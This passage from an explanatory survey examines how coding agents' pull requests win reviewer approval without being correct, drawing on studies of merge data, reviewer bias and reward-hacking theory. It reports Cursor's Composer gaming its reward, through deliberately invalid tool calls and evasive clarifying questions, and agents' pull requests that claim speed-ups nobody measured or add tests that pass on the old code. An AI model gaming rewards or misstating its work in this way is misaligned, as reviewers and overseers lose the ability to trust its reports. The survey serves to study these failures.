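# Coding agents that optimize for reviewer approval rather than correctness

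## What an approval gate is and why approval can part from correctness

A coding agent is an AI system that edits code, runs tools and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. It usually submits its work as a pull request, which is a proposed code change with a written description. The approval gate is the point at which a person decides whether to accept the change into the project, which programmers call merging it. Agents now submit many pull requests. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents' attempts to speed up software, used a version of the public dataset AIDev that contained 2.7 million pull requests opened by coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub.

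A company that builds coding agents can use reviewers' verdicts to train or select them. The verdicts are plentiful, inexpensive to collect, and made by people who know the project. But a verdict records what a reviewer believed about a change, so the agent gets credit for whatever produced that belief, whether or not the code works.

### One pull request, from task to merge

Someone at Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, asked the coding agent Devin to speed up a function that computes bookable time slots. Devin did the work in its own environment and linked to the session in its pull request, which Qi and colleagues later analyzed. GitHub's own agent, Copilot, leaves a similar log of the tools it used and what GitHub calls its "internal monologue". The log is the only place a reviewer might find approaches the agent tried and dropped, but it has to be opened separately, and the reviewer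 can approve the pull request without reading it.

The diff is the set of lines that a pull request adds and removes. Devin's diff added 86 lines and removed 24 across two files, with a faster lookup in one and a new test in the other. A diff shows what changed, but it makes missing code hard to notice and leaves out most of the untouched code that depends on the changed lines. The owner of the audio library wavesurfer.js merged a 19-line change by OpenAI's agent Codex four minutes after opening it. The change was meant to store frequency data so that zooming would not recompute it. The new code checks whether the stored data is still valid by comparing a field with the current audio, but no line ever sets that field, so the program keeps recomputing the data.

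Devin also wrote the description, which gives the old running time as about 6 seconds and the new one as about 70 milliseconds. A reviewer sees such figures but not how they were measured. In a pull request for an add-on to the graphics program Blender, both the before and after timings came from the same version of the code. When Qi and colleagues ran the two versions themselves, the new one was 57 times slower on one benchmark.

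The reviewer next sees whether the proposed change passed the automated tests, which run on the project's servers. (By default, the tests on Copilot's pull requests don't run until a person clicks a button, because the runs can have access to secrets, according to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*.) A pass means only that the code satisfied the existing tests, some of which the agent may have written. Devin's new test fails any version of the function that takes longer than two seconds. It would catch a return to the old code but miss a later change that made the function take 0.7 seconds, ten times longer than advertised. Other tests would not catch even a return to the old code. Copilot gave the build tool rsbuild a test with a limit of 100 milliseconds for an operation that had taken about 41 microseconds before the fix. Of the 28 merged fixes whose tests Qi and colleagues could run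 on the old code, 17 had tests that passed there too.

Three minutes after Devin opened the pull request, a Cal.com maintainer (someone with authority over what goes into the project) suggested tightening the limit to one second. A second maintainer approved the change with "LGTM", short for "looks good to me", and the first merged it 1.1 hours after Devin had opened it. The function may well be 85 times faster, as Devin wrote, but nobody in the thread reported re-running the measurement.

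Many agent-written changes get less attention than this one. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), half of the agent-written changes drew no review comments, against 37.9% of human-written ones, and most often the only person to examine an agent's change was the one who had set the agent to work. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 57.6% of the reviewed agent pull requests had reviews from automated agents only, and 8.1% from humans only. People can, however, read a change without leaving a comment. GitHub protects some independence where a project requires approvals, because an approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count. But administrators can now let an approval from Copilot's automated reviewer count, an option that GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes as off by default.

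An approval applies to the diff as it stood when the reviewer approved it, and projects can set GitHub to dismiss the approval when someone pushes new code. After the merge, little remains of the review beyond the approval itself. Rejections often come without an explanation too. Qi and colleagues found no stated reason in 61% of 480 rejections, and *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) found no clear feedback in 67.9% of its sample.

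### Correctness and approvability

A change is correct if it does what the requester asked without breaking anything else, whatever the reviewer believes. Its approvability is how likely the reviewer is to approve it, for good reasons or bad.

Whether a code change gets approved can depend on who submits it. Devin once proposed deleting two lines from the AI framework crewAI that it said duplicated text in a prompt. The pull request received an automated review comment but no approval, and Devin closed it for inactivity eight days later. Four weeks after that, a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes later. Projects can also accept incorrect code. The Java library java-util accepted a faster search from an agent that missed keys inserted in descending order, a bug the project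 later fixed.

Qi and colleagues rebuilt 30 merged fixes and timed the code before and after each one to see how often such fixes work. Eighteen achieved the speed-up that the agent had claimed, three fell short of it, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behavior in ways that their descriptions didn't mention. The sample favors small, self-contained fixes, whose gains are the most likely to disappear, so nine in 30 may overstate how often merged fixes in general fail to bring a significant gain.

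Rejections are also a noisy label for code quality. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests and found a clear failure by the agent in 35.7%. Another 31.2% were closed because of duplicates, inactivity or other workflow reasons, and 33.1% had no visible reason. Training that treated every rejection as a sign of bad code would have no clear basis for doing so in most of these cases.

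### What earns the approval

Some features that raise approval are part of good work. Readable code is easier to maintain and a small diff is easier to check, so an agent that writes this way more often has improved, even if it learned to do so by optimizing for merge rates.

Other features are real evidence about the work. The best example is a test that anyone can run, which fails on the old code and passes on the new code. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes another kind of evidence. The agent cites terminal logs and test output for its statements, so a user can trace what it did.

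The remaining features, such as a speed-up figure that nobody measured or a confident paragraph about edge cases that the agent never tried, only impress the reviewer. One way to spot them is to ask whether a wrong change could have them as easily as a correct one. A wrong change can easily have a polished description, but it will have trouble passing a test that exposes the original fault.

These features have to be sorted case by case, because the same label covers very different things. "Includes a test" is true of the rsbuild change above. A diff may be small because the agent skipped the hard part. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that agents' pull requests rejected for poor design often lacked a rationale, and recommends attaching a "confidence card" with the plan, the assumptions, the alternatives considered and the known edge cases. The card would help a reviewer a good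 deal if the agent had really considered alternatives, but a language model can fill it in just as fluently if it had not. None of this establishes that reviewers are swayed by features that are merely impressive, but a verdict without reasons doesn't show which kind of feature led to it.

### Three routes from verdict to behavior

Approval shapes an agent most directly through training. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule gives each of a model's attempts a number, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with live users. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes training an autocomplete model on which of its suggestions people accept and reject. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe converting users' responses to Cursor's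 agent, Composer, into reward and shipping a new version as often as every five hours. They expect future feedback to be rarer and to concern "a complete outcome rather than a single edit", which also describes a verdict on a pull request. OpenAI trained codex-1, the model behind the first release of Codex, to produce code that "closely mirrors human style and PR preferences", but its announcement does not explain how it measured those preferences.

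A developer can also use merge rate to choose among models, prompts or designs without changing any model. GitHub (2026) made such a comparison for a memory feature in Copilot. Developers merged 90% of pull requests with the feature and 83% without it, and the company concluded that they were "getting the desired results more often". That may be true, but the merge rate would also have risen if the feature had only made Copilot better at matching its reviewers' preferences.

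That memory feature illustrates the remaining route, in which agents keep notes for later tasks. Copilot stores facts about a project and the preferences of individual users. According to GitHub, it links each fact to specific lines of code, rechecks those lines before using the fact, and deletes notes that go unused for 28 days. Some facts come from pull requests that were closed without merging. Copilot checks preferences less strictly, using "its best judgment" on whether one still applies. GitHub describes notes on conventions and working style, and doesn't mention a record of what got approved. Still, a note that a certain maintainer likes benchmark figures in the description would fit the format, and Copilot couldn't check it against the code.

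### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way its designers did not intend. Cursor has published two cases from its coding agent, Composer, which acts through tool calls, commands in a fixed format that read a file or run a program. In the first case, Cursor initially discarded training examples that contained an invalid call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid the penalty. In the second, part of the reward depended on Composer's edits. Composer increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalized for code it did not write. Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward.

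Composer could have learned the trick with the broken calls without a plan or intent to deceive, although Jackson and colleagues write that the model "figured out" how to do it. Suppose the model occasionally garbles a call by accident. On hard tasks, the garbled attempts incur no penalty, while most of the well-formed ones fail and incur one. Each update makes the penalized behavior a little rarer, so garbled calls make up a growing share of what the model does on hard tasks. A phrase in pull request descriptions that happened to coincide with merges could spread in the same way.

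Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) made the idea precise in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They separate the true reward R, which captures what the designers want, from a proxy reward R̃, which is used in training. A proxy is unhackable if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected true reward. When every possible way of behaving is allowed, including randomized ones, two reward functions meet this condition only if one of them is constant, meaning it gives everything the same score. Approval is therefore hackable in principle as a stand-in for correctness, but so is almost any proxy, and the theorem doesn't establish how often hacking will happen in practice.

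*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition that is easier to apply. It starts with a base policy, π_base, an ordinary way of behaving under which proxy and true reward are correlated. Optimizing the proxy produces a new policy π, and this counts as reward hacking if J(π, R) < J(π_base, R), where J is the expected true reward. For a coding agent, π_base could be the agent before any training on merges, and the inequality would hold if that training made it write fewer correct changes. If the agent's changes stayed equally good and were only better presented, this would not count as reward hacking. Its merge rate would still be misleading, because the overall approval rate rises whether reviewers approve more of the correct changes or more of the incorrect ones.

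Jackson and colleagues argue that a model can get away with cheating less easily with live users than on a simulated benchmark, because users want to get things done and each attempted hack exposes a flaw in the reward. This seems right for faults that users run into quickly. The argument is much weaker for a fault such as a search that misses keys inserted in one particular order, which may be discovered long after the merge.

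### The case for approval as a target

There is also a serious argument for seeking approval. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed "approval-directed" agents as an alternative to agents that pursue goals. Such an agent has an overseer, a person who judges its actions. It estimates how highly the overseer would rate each possible action if the overseer considered it at length, and it takes the action with the highest expected rating. It needs no goal of its own. When playing chess, for example, it would make the moves that the overseer thinks are good.

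Such an agent is appealing largely because of how it fails. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem and resist correction, whereas on Christiano's account, an approval-directed agent with an apathetic overseer would just do lackluster work, and someone would soon notice. Designers also have less to settle in advance, because the agent will accept changes to its design, or a better-informed overseer, whenever its current overseer approves. One objection is that predicting ratings may require goal-directed reasoning inside the agent. Christiano replied that the overseer's approval could govern those internal steps too.

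The drawback is that the agent does no better than the weaker of the two parties, since it takes an action only if the action looks good to both. The proposal also depends on an overseer who can judge well. Christiano acknowledged that an overseer might rate some actions highly because the overseer didn't understand them, and that an agent maximizing approval might find and take those actions.

A merge decision differs greatly from the rating Christiano had in mind, which is the one an overseer would give a single action after a few hours' thought. Later proposals for "myopic" training also evaluate one action at a time. A reviewer at an approval gate judges a finished set of actions in whatever time is available. Among the performance fixes that Qi and colleagues studied, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it was 1.2 hours, and fixes were often merged without review.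 Even among the rejected fixes, only 3% of the threads contained a request for a measurement.

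## What sways reviewers of human-written changes

Researchers have studied the approval of human-written code for much longer than the approval of agents' code. In most studies, they search the records of old pull requests, sometimes millions of them, for features that correlate with a merge, but these correlations don't show what caused it. If authors with many earlier merges do better, their reputation may have swayed the reviewer, or they may write better code. To separate the two explanations, researchers have to show reviewers the same code under different labels, and few have done so.

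### The author

Gousios, Pinzger and van Deursen (2014) examined 291 GitHub projects and found that relatively few factors affected the decision to merge, and that only a small minority of rejections were for technical reasons. *Influence of Social and Technical Factors for Evaluating Contribution in GitHub* (Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb, 2014) used 659,501 closed pull requests from 12,482 projects to compare contributors' social ties with signs of technical care, such as tests. It estimated how each feature relates to acceptance when the others stay the same.

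The results are odds ratios, and each one is the number by which a feature multiplies the odds that a pull request is accepted. Projects in the sample accepted 72% of pull requests, which is odds of about 2.6 to 1. Including tests had an odds ratio of 1.17, enough to raise a 72% chance to about 75%. Earlier activity in the project had an odds ratio of 1.36 for each standard deviation. When the author followed the GitHub account of the person who closed the pull request, the odds ratio was 2.87, enough to raise a 72% chance to about 88%.

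Later data cast doubt on the largest of these figures. *Pull Request Decision Explained* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) covers 3.3 million pull requests from 11,230 projects and counts a follow only if it came before the pull request. When someone other than the contributor made the decision, a follow had an odds ratio of 1.01, statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Tsay and colleagues did not include this timing condition in their definition, so some contributors in their data may have followed a maintainer because of a merge. The studies also cover different projects and adjust for different features, which could explain part of the gap.

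Of the 46 features in Zhang and colleagues' main model, five accounted for about 83% of the variance that it explained. The most important was whether the author also closed the pull request, with or without merging it, which happened in 43.6% of cases. Many authors merge their own pull requests, but the odds of a merge were only about half as high when the author made the decision as when someone else did. A likely reason is that authors withdraw pull requests after comments expose a problem. Outside contributors can also close their own pull requests but not merge them.

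The effect of an author's track record, meaning earlier merges and rejections in the same repository, is hard to measure in these data. When someone other than the author decided, each standard deviation in the number of earlier pull requests had an odds ratio of 1.10 for acceptance. Core team membership had an odds ratio of 1.29 overall but only 1.02 when someone else decided (1.13 in a larger sample with fewer features). Much of the insiders' advantage therefore seems to come from deciding on their own work rather than from colleagues' deference. Zhang and colleagues left out the share of an author's earlier pull requests that succeeded, which is what most people would mean by a good record, because it correlated too closely with core membership. Among agents' performance fixes, Qi and colleagues found that acceptance rose with track record, from 31–37% to 70%.

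A reviewer may also react to who the author appears to be. *Gender differences and bias in open source* (Terrell, Kofink and colleagues, 2017) linked GitHub accounts to the gender listed on their owners' profiles on the social network Google+. Projects merged 78.7% of women's pull requests and 74.6% of men's. Among outsiders, people with no authority over the project, the acceptance rate was 12.0% lower for women whose profiles revealed their gender than for those whose profiles did not. For men, the difference was 3.8%.

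But people who show a photo and a recognizable name may differ in other ways from people who don't. When Terrell and colleagues matched pull requests on other measured characteristics, identifiable men were only 1.2% ahead of identifiable women, and men and women with neutral profiles did not differ significantly. They write that their data do not prove bias by individuals.

### Bots before coding agents

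Bots opened pull requests long before coding agents existed. *Bots Don't Mind Waiting, Do They?* (Wyrich, Ghit and colleagues, 2021) compared the outcomes of bots' and people's pull requests. According to a summary by Qi and colleagues, projects merged 37% of the bots' pull requests and 73% of the people's.

The bots did different work from people, so this isn't necessarily prejudice against machines. *Dependency management bots in open-source systems* looked at 54 tools from a dataset of bots and found that only 10 met a strict definition. Nine of them updated dependencies, the outside libraries that a project relies on. A fair test would compare such updates with the same updates from people.

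Merge rates also fall when reviewers neglect pull requests. *Perception and Acceptance of an Autonomous Refactoring Bot* (2020) followed a team for 41 days while a bot proposed refactorings, which reorganize code without changing what it does. The team accepted 10 of the bot's 14 pull requests and rejected none. The other four were still open at the end, and few people had felt responsible for reviewing the bot's work. Because team members knew the author was a bot, they assumed it would not know what the original code was for and looked mainly for logical errors.

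### The description and the tests

*Generative AI for Pull Request Descriptions* (Xiao, Hata and colleagues, 2024) studied an early Copilot feature that generated descriptions for human-written pull requests. A developer put a marker in the description, and GPT-4 replaced it with a summary, a list of changes or a poem. Projects merged 84% of the 18,256 pull requests with generated text and 71% of 54,188 others from the same group of projects.

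To isolate the effect of Copilot text, Xiao and colleagues reweighted the pull requests so that those with and without it were similar on 17 characteristics, including the size of the change, the author's experience and the project's popularity. The odds ratio for a merge was then 1.57 (95% confidence interval 1.35 to 1.84). They describe this as a 1.57 times higher likelihood, which overstates the effect. Projects had merged 76% of the closed pull requests without Copilot text, and an odds ratio of 1.57 would raise that to about 83%.

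Reweighting cannot correct for traits that nobody recorded. Developers who got early access to the tool and chose to use it may have been more diligent than their colleagues, or better known to the reviewers. Reweighting on some of the 17 characteristics is also a problem, because the tool could have changed them. The typical description with Copilot text was about five times as long as the typical one without it, yet the reweighting evens out description length, along with the number of comments and reviewers. The estimate therefore isn't a clean measure of the effect of switching the feature on.

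Xiao and colleagues also did not check whether the merged code was correct. A good summary might help a reviewer understand sound code sooner, which would be a real improvement, or it might only reassure the reviewer. Some developers distrusted the summaries. One deleted superfluous statements about how the change improved the software, and another crossed out a summary and wrote "Nope, you didn't get it this time".

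The length of a description alone seems to have very little effect. In Zhang and colleagues' data, description length had an odds ratio of 1.04 per standard deviation. When someone other than the author decided, the ratio was 1.02 and not significant. If descriptions sway reviewers, they must do so mostly through their content or style.

*Does Code Quality Affect Pull Request Acceptance?* (2019) describes a survey in which reviewers named the importance of the targeted area, test cases and code quality as the most important factors. Merge records only partly support the weight they gave to tests. Tsay and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.17 for including tests, but Zhang and colleagues found 1.00, or no association, when someone other than the submitter decided. Measuring only whether tests were included may hide a real effect, because maintainers in an earlier study that Tsay and colleagues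 cite expected tests with new features but not always with small fixes, and were more lenient with authors they trusted.

Automated test results were more clearly associated with acceptance. In projects that ran the tests, the odds ratio for acceptance was 0.65 for each standard deviation increase in the share of failed runs. Findings about the size of a change conflict. Tsay and colleagues found an odds ratio of 0.74 for each standard deviation increase in lines changed, while Zhang and colleagues found 1.00.

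### The same code under different labels

*Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 447 software engineers at Microsoft. Each engineer reviewed four code snippets, three of which came from earlier review experiments by Spadini and colleagues and contained planted bugs. A header gave the snippet author's name, photo and job title, which was either Level 1 Engineer (a junior grade) or Principal Engineer. The accompanying message stated whether AI had helped generate the code. The researchers randomly assigned these labels to the snippets, so a consistent difference in the ratings must come from the labels.

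Engineers rated the same code about 0.15 standard deviations higher, and its author about 0.18 standard deviations more competent, when the author's job title was principal engineer. The AI label had no detectable effect, with an estimate of −0.03 for perceived competence (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.06). Butler and colleagues did not check whether each reviewer had noticed the sentence about AI, so some may have missed it. At least some noticed it, since written feedback mentioned AI in 28 of 238 cases with the label and 7 of 236 without it.

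Earlier experiments had found that people were judged more harshly for using AI. Butler and colleagues offer two explanations for why their result differed. The first is that their reviewers were used to AI, since 97.8% of the participants at Microsoft used it to generate code. At a large Chinese technology company, Gai and colleagues (2025) found that reviewers rated engineers 9% less competent when AI had assisted them, but reviewers who used AI themselves showed almost no such penalty. Schilke and Reimann (2025) are less optimistic that familiarity will remove the penalty. In thirteen experiments, on tasks from analytics to creative writing, they found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, and that the penalty was smaller but still present among evaluators who viewed technology favorably.

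The other explanation is that the label described AI as a person's tool. In a brain-imaging experiment by Huang and colleagues (2020), the label described a machine working alone, and software engineers rejected those patches more often than patches labeled as human. A coding agent that opens its own pull request resembles that machine, but many of today's reviewers resemble the engineers at Microsoft. None of these experiments tests how reviewers like those engineers respond to patches labeled as the work of a machine alone.

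Surveys are a poor substitute. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) and *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) both asked reviewers matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Neither can isolate the effect of authorship, because both always asked about the human-written pull requests first and told respondents about the comparison.

The engineers in Butler and colleagues' study rated code but did not approve or reject it, as reviewers at an approval gate would. The code author's title changed neither the number of comments they left nor their willingness to recommend the author for a job. If the shift in ratings carries over to approval decisions, it is small and would probably matter only for borderline changes.

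Comments already on a pull request might also influence the next reviewer. Tsay and colleagues found an odds ratio for merging of 0.45 for each standard deviation increase in the number of comments, although the association almost disappeared for authors who had previously been active in the project. The merge records can't show whether early criticism turns later reviewers against a change or bad changes attract more criticism.

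### Bias or a fair clue

Using the author's identity is not always a mistake. A reviewer who wants to know whether a change is correct can combine what they know of the author with what they see in the code:

odds that the change is correct = odds for this author's changes × (chance that a correct change would look like this ÷ chance that an incorrect one would)

Suppose one author's changes are correct nine times in ten and another's six times in ten, so the starting odds are 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. A reviewer quickly reads one change from each and finds nothing wrong. If correct changes pass such a read twice as often as incorrect ones, the first author's change is now about 95% likely to be correct and the second's 75%, so a reviewer who checks this little has good reason to rely on the author's reputation. If both changes instead pass a demanding test that correct changes pass fifty times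 as often as incorrect ones, the figures are 99.8% and 98.7%, and the author hardly matters.

On this reasoning, part of the effect of job titles might be fair. Reviewers can easily miss a security flaw and might sensibly suspect more of them in a junior engineer's code. But reviewers experience readability directly, and Butler and colleagues' participants also rated the same code less readable under a junior title, which looks like bias.

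Butler and colleagues also estimated how much of the difference in ordinary reviews such bias could explain. Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2022) found that senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of meeting strong pushback than junior ones in more than two million code reviews at Google. On a common scale, the effect of the title on ratings of identical code would account for roughly a third of that difference. This figure is only a rough guide because it compares ratings at one company with pushback at another. Real differences in the code or the tasks could explain the rest.

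The case for treating gender as a fair clue is much weaker, because women's pull requests did better overall. In the Google data, women also faced more pushback than men, after adjustment for seniority and tenure.

Asking reviewers is not enough to establish what influenced them. In an eye-tracking study by Ford and colleagues (2019), which Butler and colleagues cite, every participant looked at the author's profile picture while judging a pull request, but only 2% reported doing so.

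The last column of the table is a judgment of how easily an author could acquire each clue without writing better code, which also matters if the gate trains or selects authors. "Causal" means an experiment changed the label and kept the code the same.

| Factor | Association with approval | Strength of evidence | Cost of changing it without improving the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of earlier pull requests | Slightly positive | Correlational; large sample, but skill may explain it | Moderate: takes time, though trivial changes count |
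| Earlier activity in the project | Positive | Correlational | Low: comments count as activity |
| Following the maintainer | Strong in one study, absent in another | Correlational and contradictory | Very low: one click |
| Senior job title | Higher ratings of code and author | Causal for ratings at one company; untested for approval | Low if authors write their own profiles, high if an employer assigns titles |
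| Visible gender | Small gap in favor of men among outsiders | Correlational, with matching | Low: a new name and picture |
| Bot account or AI label | Negative in some studies, absent in another | Causal but mixed for labels; correlational for bots, which did different work | Low where disclosure is voluntary |
| AI-written description | Positive | Correlational, with adjustment for 17 characteristics | Very low |
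| Longer description | Close to none | Correlational | Very low |
| Including tests | Weak or none | Correlational | Low: a test may pass on the faulty code too |
| Smaller change | Positive in one study, absent in another | Correlational and contradictory | Low: split the change or skip the hard part |
| Passing automated tests | Clearly positive | Correlational, but failures are direct evidence of a problem | High, unless the author can weaken the tests |

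## What predicts acceptance of pull requests written by agents

Most research on how agents' pull requests fare uses AIDev, the dataset from which Qi and colleagues drew their performance fixes. Researchers can use it to test whether many of the factors they studied in people's pull requests also matter for agents' pull requests, though again mostly through correlations.

### The AIDev dataset

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes the dataset release that most studies use. It holds 932,791 pull requests that five coding agents opened in 116,211 repositories up to August 1, 2025. For most of them, it records only basic facts such as the title, description, agent and outcome. A curated subset adds comments, reviews, commits and a timeline of events for 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity on GitHub.

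AIDev identifies agents by the traces they leave, which *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) lists as bot accounts, labels that the agents' platforms add, and commit metadata. A pull request from an agent that left no trace can therefore end up among the human-written ones. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* checked AIDev's comparison set of 6,618 supposedly human pull requests and discarded 1,044 because bots or agents had written them.

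Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts, whereas Codex, Cursor and Claude Code (Anthropic's agent) use the account of the developer who launched them (Russo, 2026, *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*). The table shows these account types alongside the merge rates and decision times that *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (Watanabe, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) reports for the curated subset.

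| Agent | Pull requests | Account that opens them | Merged | Median time to merge or closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | Developer's | 82.6% | About 1 minute |
| Cursor | 1,541 | Developer's | 65.2% | 54 minutes |
| Claude Code | 459 | Developer's | 59.0% | 2 hours |
| Devin | 4,827 | Bot | 53.8% | 9 hours |
| Copilot | 4,970 | Bot | 43.0% | 13 hours |

All three agents that work through a developer's account have higher merge rates than the two with bot accounts. Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests in the subset, so overall figures for agents mostly reflect Codex. The agent's effect on merge rates is also hard to separate from the project's, because only 8.3% of the repositories received pull requests from more than one of the five agents, according to Russo. Vendors have since replaced the models behind these agents, so the data describe how projects treated the agents of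 2025.

### Who presses the merge button

Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, compared the widest range of factors. They computed 64 features for 40,214 pull requests (the curated subset plus AIDev's 6,618 human ones) and fitted models that predict whether a pull request gets merged. They grouped the features into six families, then removed each family to measure what share of the full model's explanatory power was lost.

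Six features describe the submitter, including the number of followers and of earlier reviews. Removing them reduced the explanatory power of the model for agents' pull requests by 76%, and that of the model for people's pull requests by 69%. Removing the description features reduced the explanatory power of the model for agents' pull requests by only 0.4%.

These results don't establish that reputation decides these cases or that descriptions hardly matter. One of the submitter features records whether the same account submitted the pull request and made the decision. When it did, the odds of a merge were 5,419 times higher for agents' pull requests and 219 times higher for people's. Such self-merges made up 77.5% of merged agent pull requests and 57.6% of merged human ones.

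Ratios that large usually mean that a feature partly restates the outcome. Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for people, whose odds of a merge were about half as high when they decided on their own work. The two studies almost certainly are not measuring the same thing. Yoshioka and colleagues do not say who counts as the decision-maker when nobody merged a pull request. They also count open pull requests, which nobody has decided on yet, as not merged.

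The study's models for single agents point the same way. Features of the submitter matter most for Codex, whose operators can, and usually do, merge its work themselves. The size of the change and its commits matter most for Copilot, and review and discussion matter most for Devin. Outcomes are much easier to predict for Codex than for the other two agents, where somebody else has to agree to the merge. Given one merged and one unmerged pull request at random, the Codex model ranks the merged one higher 99.7% of the time, compared with 81% for the Devin model and 77.5% for the Copilot model.

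Qi and colleagues looked up who merged each performance fix they studied. Operators merged their own agent's work in 81% of the merged cases for Codex, 84% for Claude Code and 95% for Cursor. For agents with bot accounts, someone else made every merge for which GitHub recorded who merged. Operators made 209 of the 306 self-merges within an hour, and 97% of those 209 had no human comment.

The 76% is therefore weak evidence that an agent's or operator's reputation persuades independent reviewers, because most of the merges behind it involved no independent reviewer. A developer may still have read Codex's output before opening the pull request and discarded the failures, which would then never appear as rejections. With Copilot or Devin, more of the failures may be public.

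The 0.4% figure is just as limited. The description family includes measures such as the number of characters and the average number of lines, which don't show whether a description is accurate or clear.

Qi and colleagues compared 1,059 agent pull requests, almost all Devin's, with 953 human ones from the same five repositories and six months. Projects merged 41% of the agents' pull requests and 80% of the people's. Someone other than the author approved 35% of the agents' and 53% of the people's. Projects merged nearly all of these approved pull requests, 95% of the agents' and 96% of the people's.

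Much of the remaining gap came from people who merged their own work without approval. Projects merged 61% of the unapproved human pull requests, with the author usually doing the merging, compared with 12% of the agents'. At the data-integration project Airbyte, third parties approved only 17 of 162 human pull requests, but 152 of the 162 were merged. Counting only merges by someone other than the author, the rates were 39% for agents and 35% for people, a difference that could be chance. Part of the difference in raw merge rates comes from who has permission to merge, so those rates exaggerate any preference these projects have for people's code.

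### How much human review there is

Self-merging is one reason so little review appears in the data. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, 61.4% of the agents' pull requests in the curated subset had no recorded review, and another 22.7% had reviews from automated agents only. That leaves 15.9% with any recorded human participation. The true share is higher by an unknown amount, because silent reviews leave no record.

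In repositories that received pull requests from both agents and people, humans took a recorded part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's, so projects do not seem to neglect agents' work in particular. However, about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. Counting comments therefore overstates how much evaluation agents' work receives.

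*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports more recent figures, from repositories for AI research and development up to the middle of 2026. The share of pull requests with a formal review by another person was typically 8.1 percentage points lower among those with traces of AI use, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with AI traces and to 46% for the rest.

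Russo found that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in the curated subset were accepted within six minutes of opening, while those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. A reviewer can check a typo fix in six minutes, but for many other changes a merge that fast reflects either trust or checking done elsewhere.

Studies disagree about what a review predicts. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (Nachuma and Zibran, 2026) found that having at least one review was the strongest correlate of a merge, after adjusting for the agent and the size of the change. However, AIDev's table of reviews includes approvals, so this measure may partly record the decision it is meant to predict. Among performance fixes, 40% of those merged and 38% of those rejected had a review or comment from another account. Only approval differed clearly between the two groups, at 28% of merged fixes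 and 1% of rejected ones. In Yoshioka and colleagues' models, each extra reviewer comment was associated with 2.8% lower odds of a merge for agents' pull requests and 2.7% higher odds for people's.

The comments may mean different things, since a long thread under an agent's change can be a list of fixes. Nachuma and Zibran also read 60 threads and found that all 30 merged pull requests among them had gone through concrete feedback followed by targeted revisions. But in a larger sample of 364 merged pull requests, Peralta and colleagues found no feedback loop and no commits by a reviewer in 79.1% of them. Nachuma and Zibran had picked their sample partly by judgment, which probably favored threads with more discussion.

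### Description style, across agents and within them

Watanabe and colleagues compared the five agents on 11 features of their pull requests, including the length of the description and its use of headings, lists, code blocks, emoji and polite phrases. Codex used headings and lists especially often, and had the highest merge rate and the fastest decisions. They conclude that more structured descriptions are associated with faster responses, and that the way agents communicate a change is associated with how reviewers respond to it.

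The paper notes that task type, project norms and code complexity may explain the differences. Another problem is that every description feature except length is measured as a density per 1,000 characters, which inflates the scores of Codex's very short descriptions. Two headings in 250 characters give a density of 8, while six headings in 2,500 characters give 2.4, although most readers would call the second description more structured. With only five agents to compare, an effect of structured descriptions is hard to distinguish from Codex's high acceptance rate.

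*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) uses only what is visible when a pull request opens. Its best models reached an F1 score above 0.95, which combines the share of predicted merges that were real with the share of real merges the model found. Predicting a merge every time would score about 0.87 on the agents' closed pull requests. The paper lists "textual clarity" among the most influential predictors, but this is limited support for the importance of text, because the text features are things like the length of the title and body and the presence of links or code blocks. The listed features also leave out which agent wrote the change and what the submitter had done before, so the model could be using text length as a clue to both.

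Qi and colleagues tested whether style still matters when the agent stays the same. In their pooled data of 1,105 performance fixes that projects had merged or rejected, the rejected fixes had longer descriptions, with a median of 271 words compared with 97 for the merged ones. They also had more headings, bullet points, bold text, emoji and hype words. This pooled pattern conflicts with Watanabe and colleagues' finding about headings and lists.

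When Copilot, Codex and Devin were analyzed separately, the differences in length, bullet points, bold text, hype words and numerical claims disappeared. The only remaining differences were that rejected Copilot fixes had one extra heading and more often opened with "This PR". The pooled difference came from the agents' templates. Codex typically wrote 39 words and had 73% of its fixes accepted, compared with 393 words and 50% for Copilot. Devin was also wordy, and projects accepted 30% of its fixes.

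In a hypothetical example, agent A usually writes short descriptions and agent B usually writes long ones. Each opens 100 pull requests, and reviewers ignore length.

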